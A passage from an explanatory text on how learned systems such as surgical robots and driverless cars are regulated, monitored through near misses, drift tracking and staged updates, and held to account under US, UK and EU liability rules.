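The maker of learned software may want to retrain it after approval. Under US rules, a maker must generally make a new submission if a change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since the end of 2022, US law has allowed the FDA to authorise a *predetermined change control plan*, in which the maker describes the planned changes, how it will develop and test them, and their risks. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission each time.

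For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain a camera robot on new surgeons' ratings, as long as the updated version keeps the instruments in view at least as often as the old one on a fixed set of recordings. The plan would not cover using the same robot to cut tissue. A plan for preference training should also specify who will supply the new labels, since different raters could change the robot's behaviour even if the code stayed the same.

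US driving rules rely more on action after release. Carmakers certify their own vehicles as meeting federal standards, and the federal government doesn't approve each version of the driving software. States can set their own conditions for driverless service. NHTSA requires companies to report crashes, can investigate suspected defects and can order recalls. Since June 2025, its reporting thresholds for property damage have been closer to those for human drivers, which makes comparisons easier. Under the new international regulation, by contrast, a manufacturer makes its safety argument before approval, then monitors the car in use.

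The American system let Waymo correct its cars within days, without waiting for permission, but it also let the faulty August release reach the whole fleet. The FDA's approach protects better against bad updates, though it can also delay good ones.

### Watching for change

#### Near misses and takeovers

Crashes are too rare to show quickly that a software update has made a fleet less safe. Suppose a fleet drives 2 million miles a week and has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.3 a week. An update that doubled the rate would raise this to 2.7 a week. But even with the old software, the fleet would have three or more crashes in about 15% of weeks, so engineers might need months to be sure the rate had risen. If the fleet also had 100 near misses a week and the update doubled those, the change would be obvious within days.

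Near misses are useful only if they rise and fall with real danger, so engineers should check which kinds came before past crashes. They also need evidence from outside the machine, because a car that fails to detect a cyclist will not record a near miss with one. In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded cars that passed illegally. Hospitals could similarly have surgeons review a random sample of operations in which the robot reported no problem.

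Takeover rates can fall because the machine has improved or because its supervisors have stopped paying attention, so engineers should keep reviewing samples of operation in which no one took over. For driverless cars, they should also check remote assistants' answers, since one car drove past a bus after an assistant gave it a wrong answer.

#### Drift

Conditions can change even when the software stays the same. Suppose a fleet has 0.5 injury crashes per million miles in one city and 1.0 in a harder one. If the harder city's share of the driving grows from 20% to 60%, the overall rate rises from 0.6 to 0.8, although the cars drive no worse in either place. A shift toward the easier city could hide worse driving. Engineers should therefore track crash rates separately by city, weather and road type, and a surgical robot's results by hospital, instrument and type of patient.

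Preferences also change over time. Passengers may want gentle driving on their first trip and brisker driving once they trust the car. Those who dislike its style may stop using it, so the remaining customers will seem more satisfied. Engineers can detect some of these changes by showing the same clip pairs to a new sample of people every few months. If support for the cautious clip falls from 70% to 50%, they can reconsider the car's style within its safety limits, but passengers' impatience does not justify shortening the minimum gap to a cyclist.

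#### Updates

A total such as 271 million miles combines many versions of the software, so most of those miles are weak evidence about last week's release. After each update, engineers should rerun the closed-loop tests, including a permanent set built from every serious past failure. Testing only the part they changed isn't enough. In the school bus fault, a new prediction method altered how the cars followed an existing rule. After the tests, engineers can release the update to a small part of the fleet, compare it with the old version on similar routes, and keep the old version ready to restore.

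### Who answers for the harm

Suppose raters consistently prefer a car that passes cyclists quickly, a company trains its policy on their answers, and the car hits a cyclist. The raters only compared clips on a screen. The company chose the question, set the minimum gap and decided to put the car on the road, so it should be held responsible for the result.

Popularity is also a weak legal defence. In a 1932 US case, two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no radios to receive the weather forecast. The court held the owners responsible even though most tugs had no radios, because a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. Likewise, a company could be careless in allowing a manoeuvre even if it showed that 90% of raters liked it.

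Some lawmakers have begun to place responsibility on the companies. The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, which the government is bringing into force in stages, makes an approved company responsible for how its self-driving system behaves. It also protects the person in the driver's seat from prosecution for most driving offences while the system drives. A 2024 European Union directive treats software as a product, so a person injured by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the maker was negligent.

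In surgery, regulators still treat the surgeon as the final decision-maker. Lee and colleagues consider this adequate for current robots but doubt it will be for more autonomous ones. Responsibility should depend on what the surgeon could see and stop. A surgeon who ignores a clear warning that the blade is near an artery shares the blame for the resulting injury. If the robot cuts in a fifth of a second without warning, the surgeon has no chance to intervene, and the manufacturer should be responsible. A hospital may be responsible if it skipped the training or used the robot on patients outside its approved conditions.

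Investigators can assign responsibility only if they can reconstruct what happened. Companies should keep the software version, sensor data, active safety limits and any human instructions from the moments before an injury. They should also keep the questions that raters answered, each rater's labels and the name of whoever approved the release. If three of 100 raters said they would have stopped the machine, but the company used only the average answer, these records would show that it had a warning.
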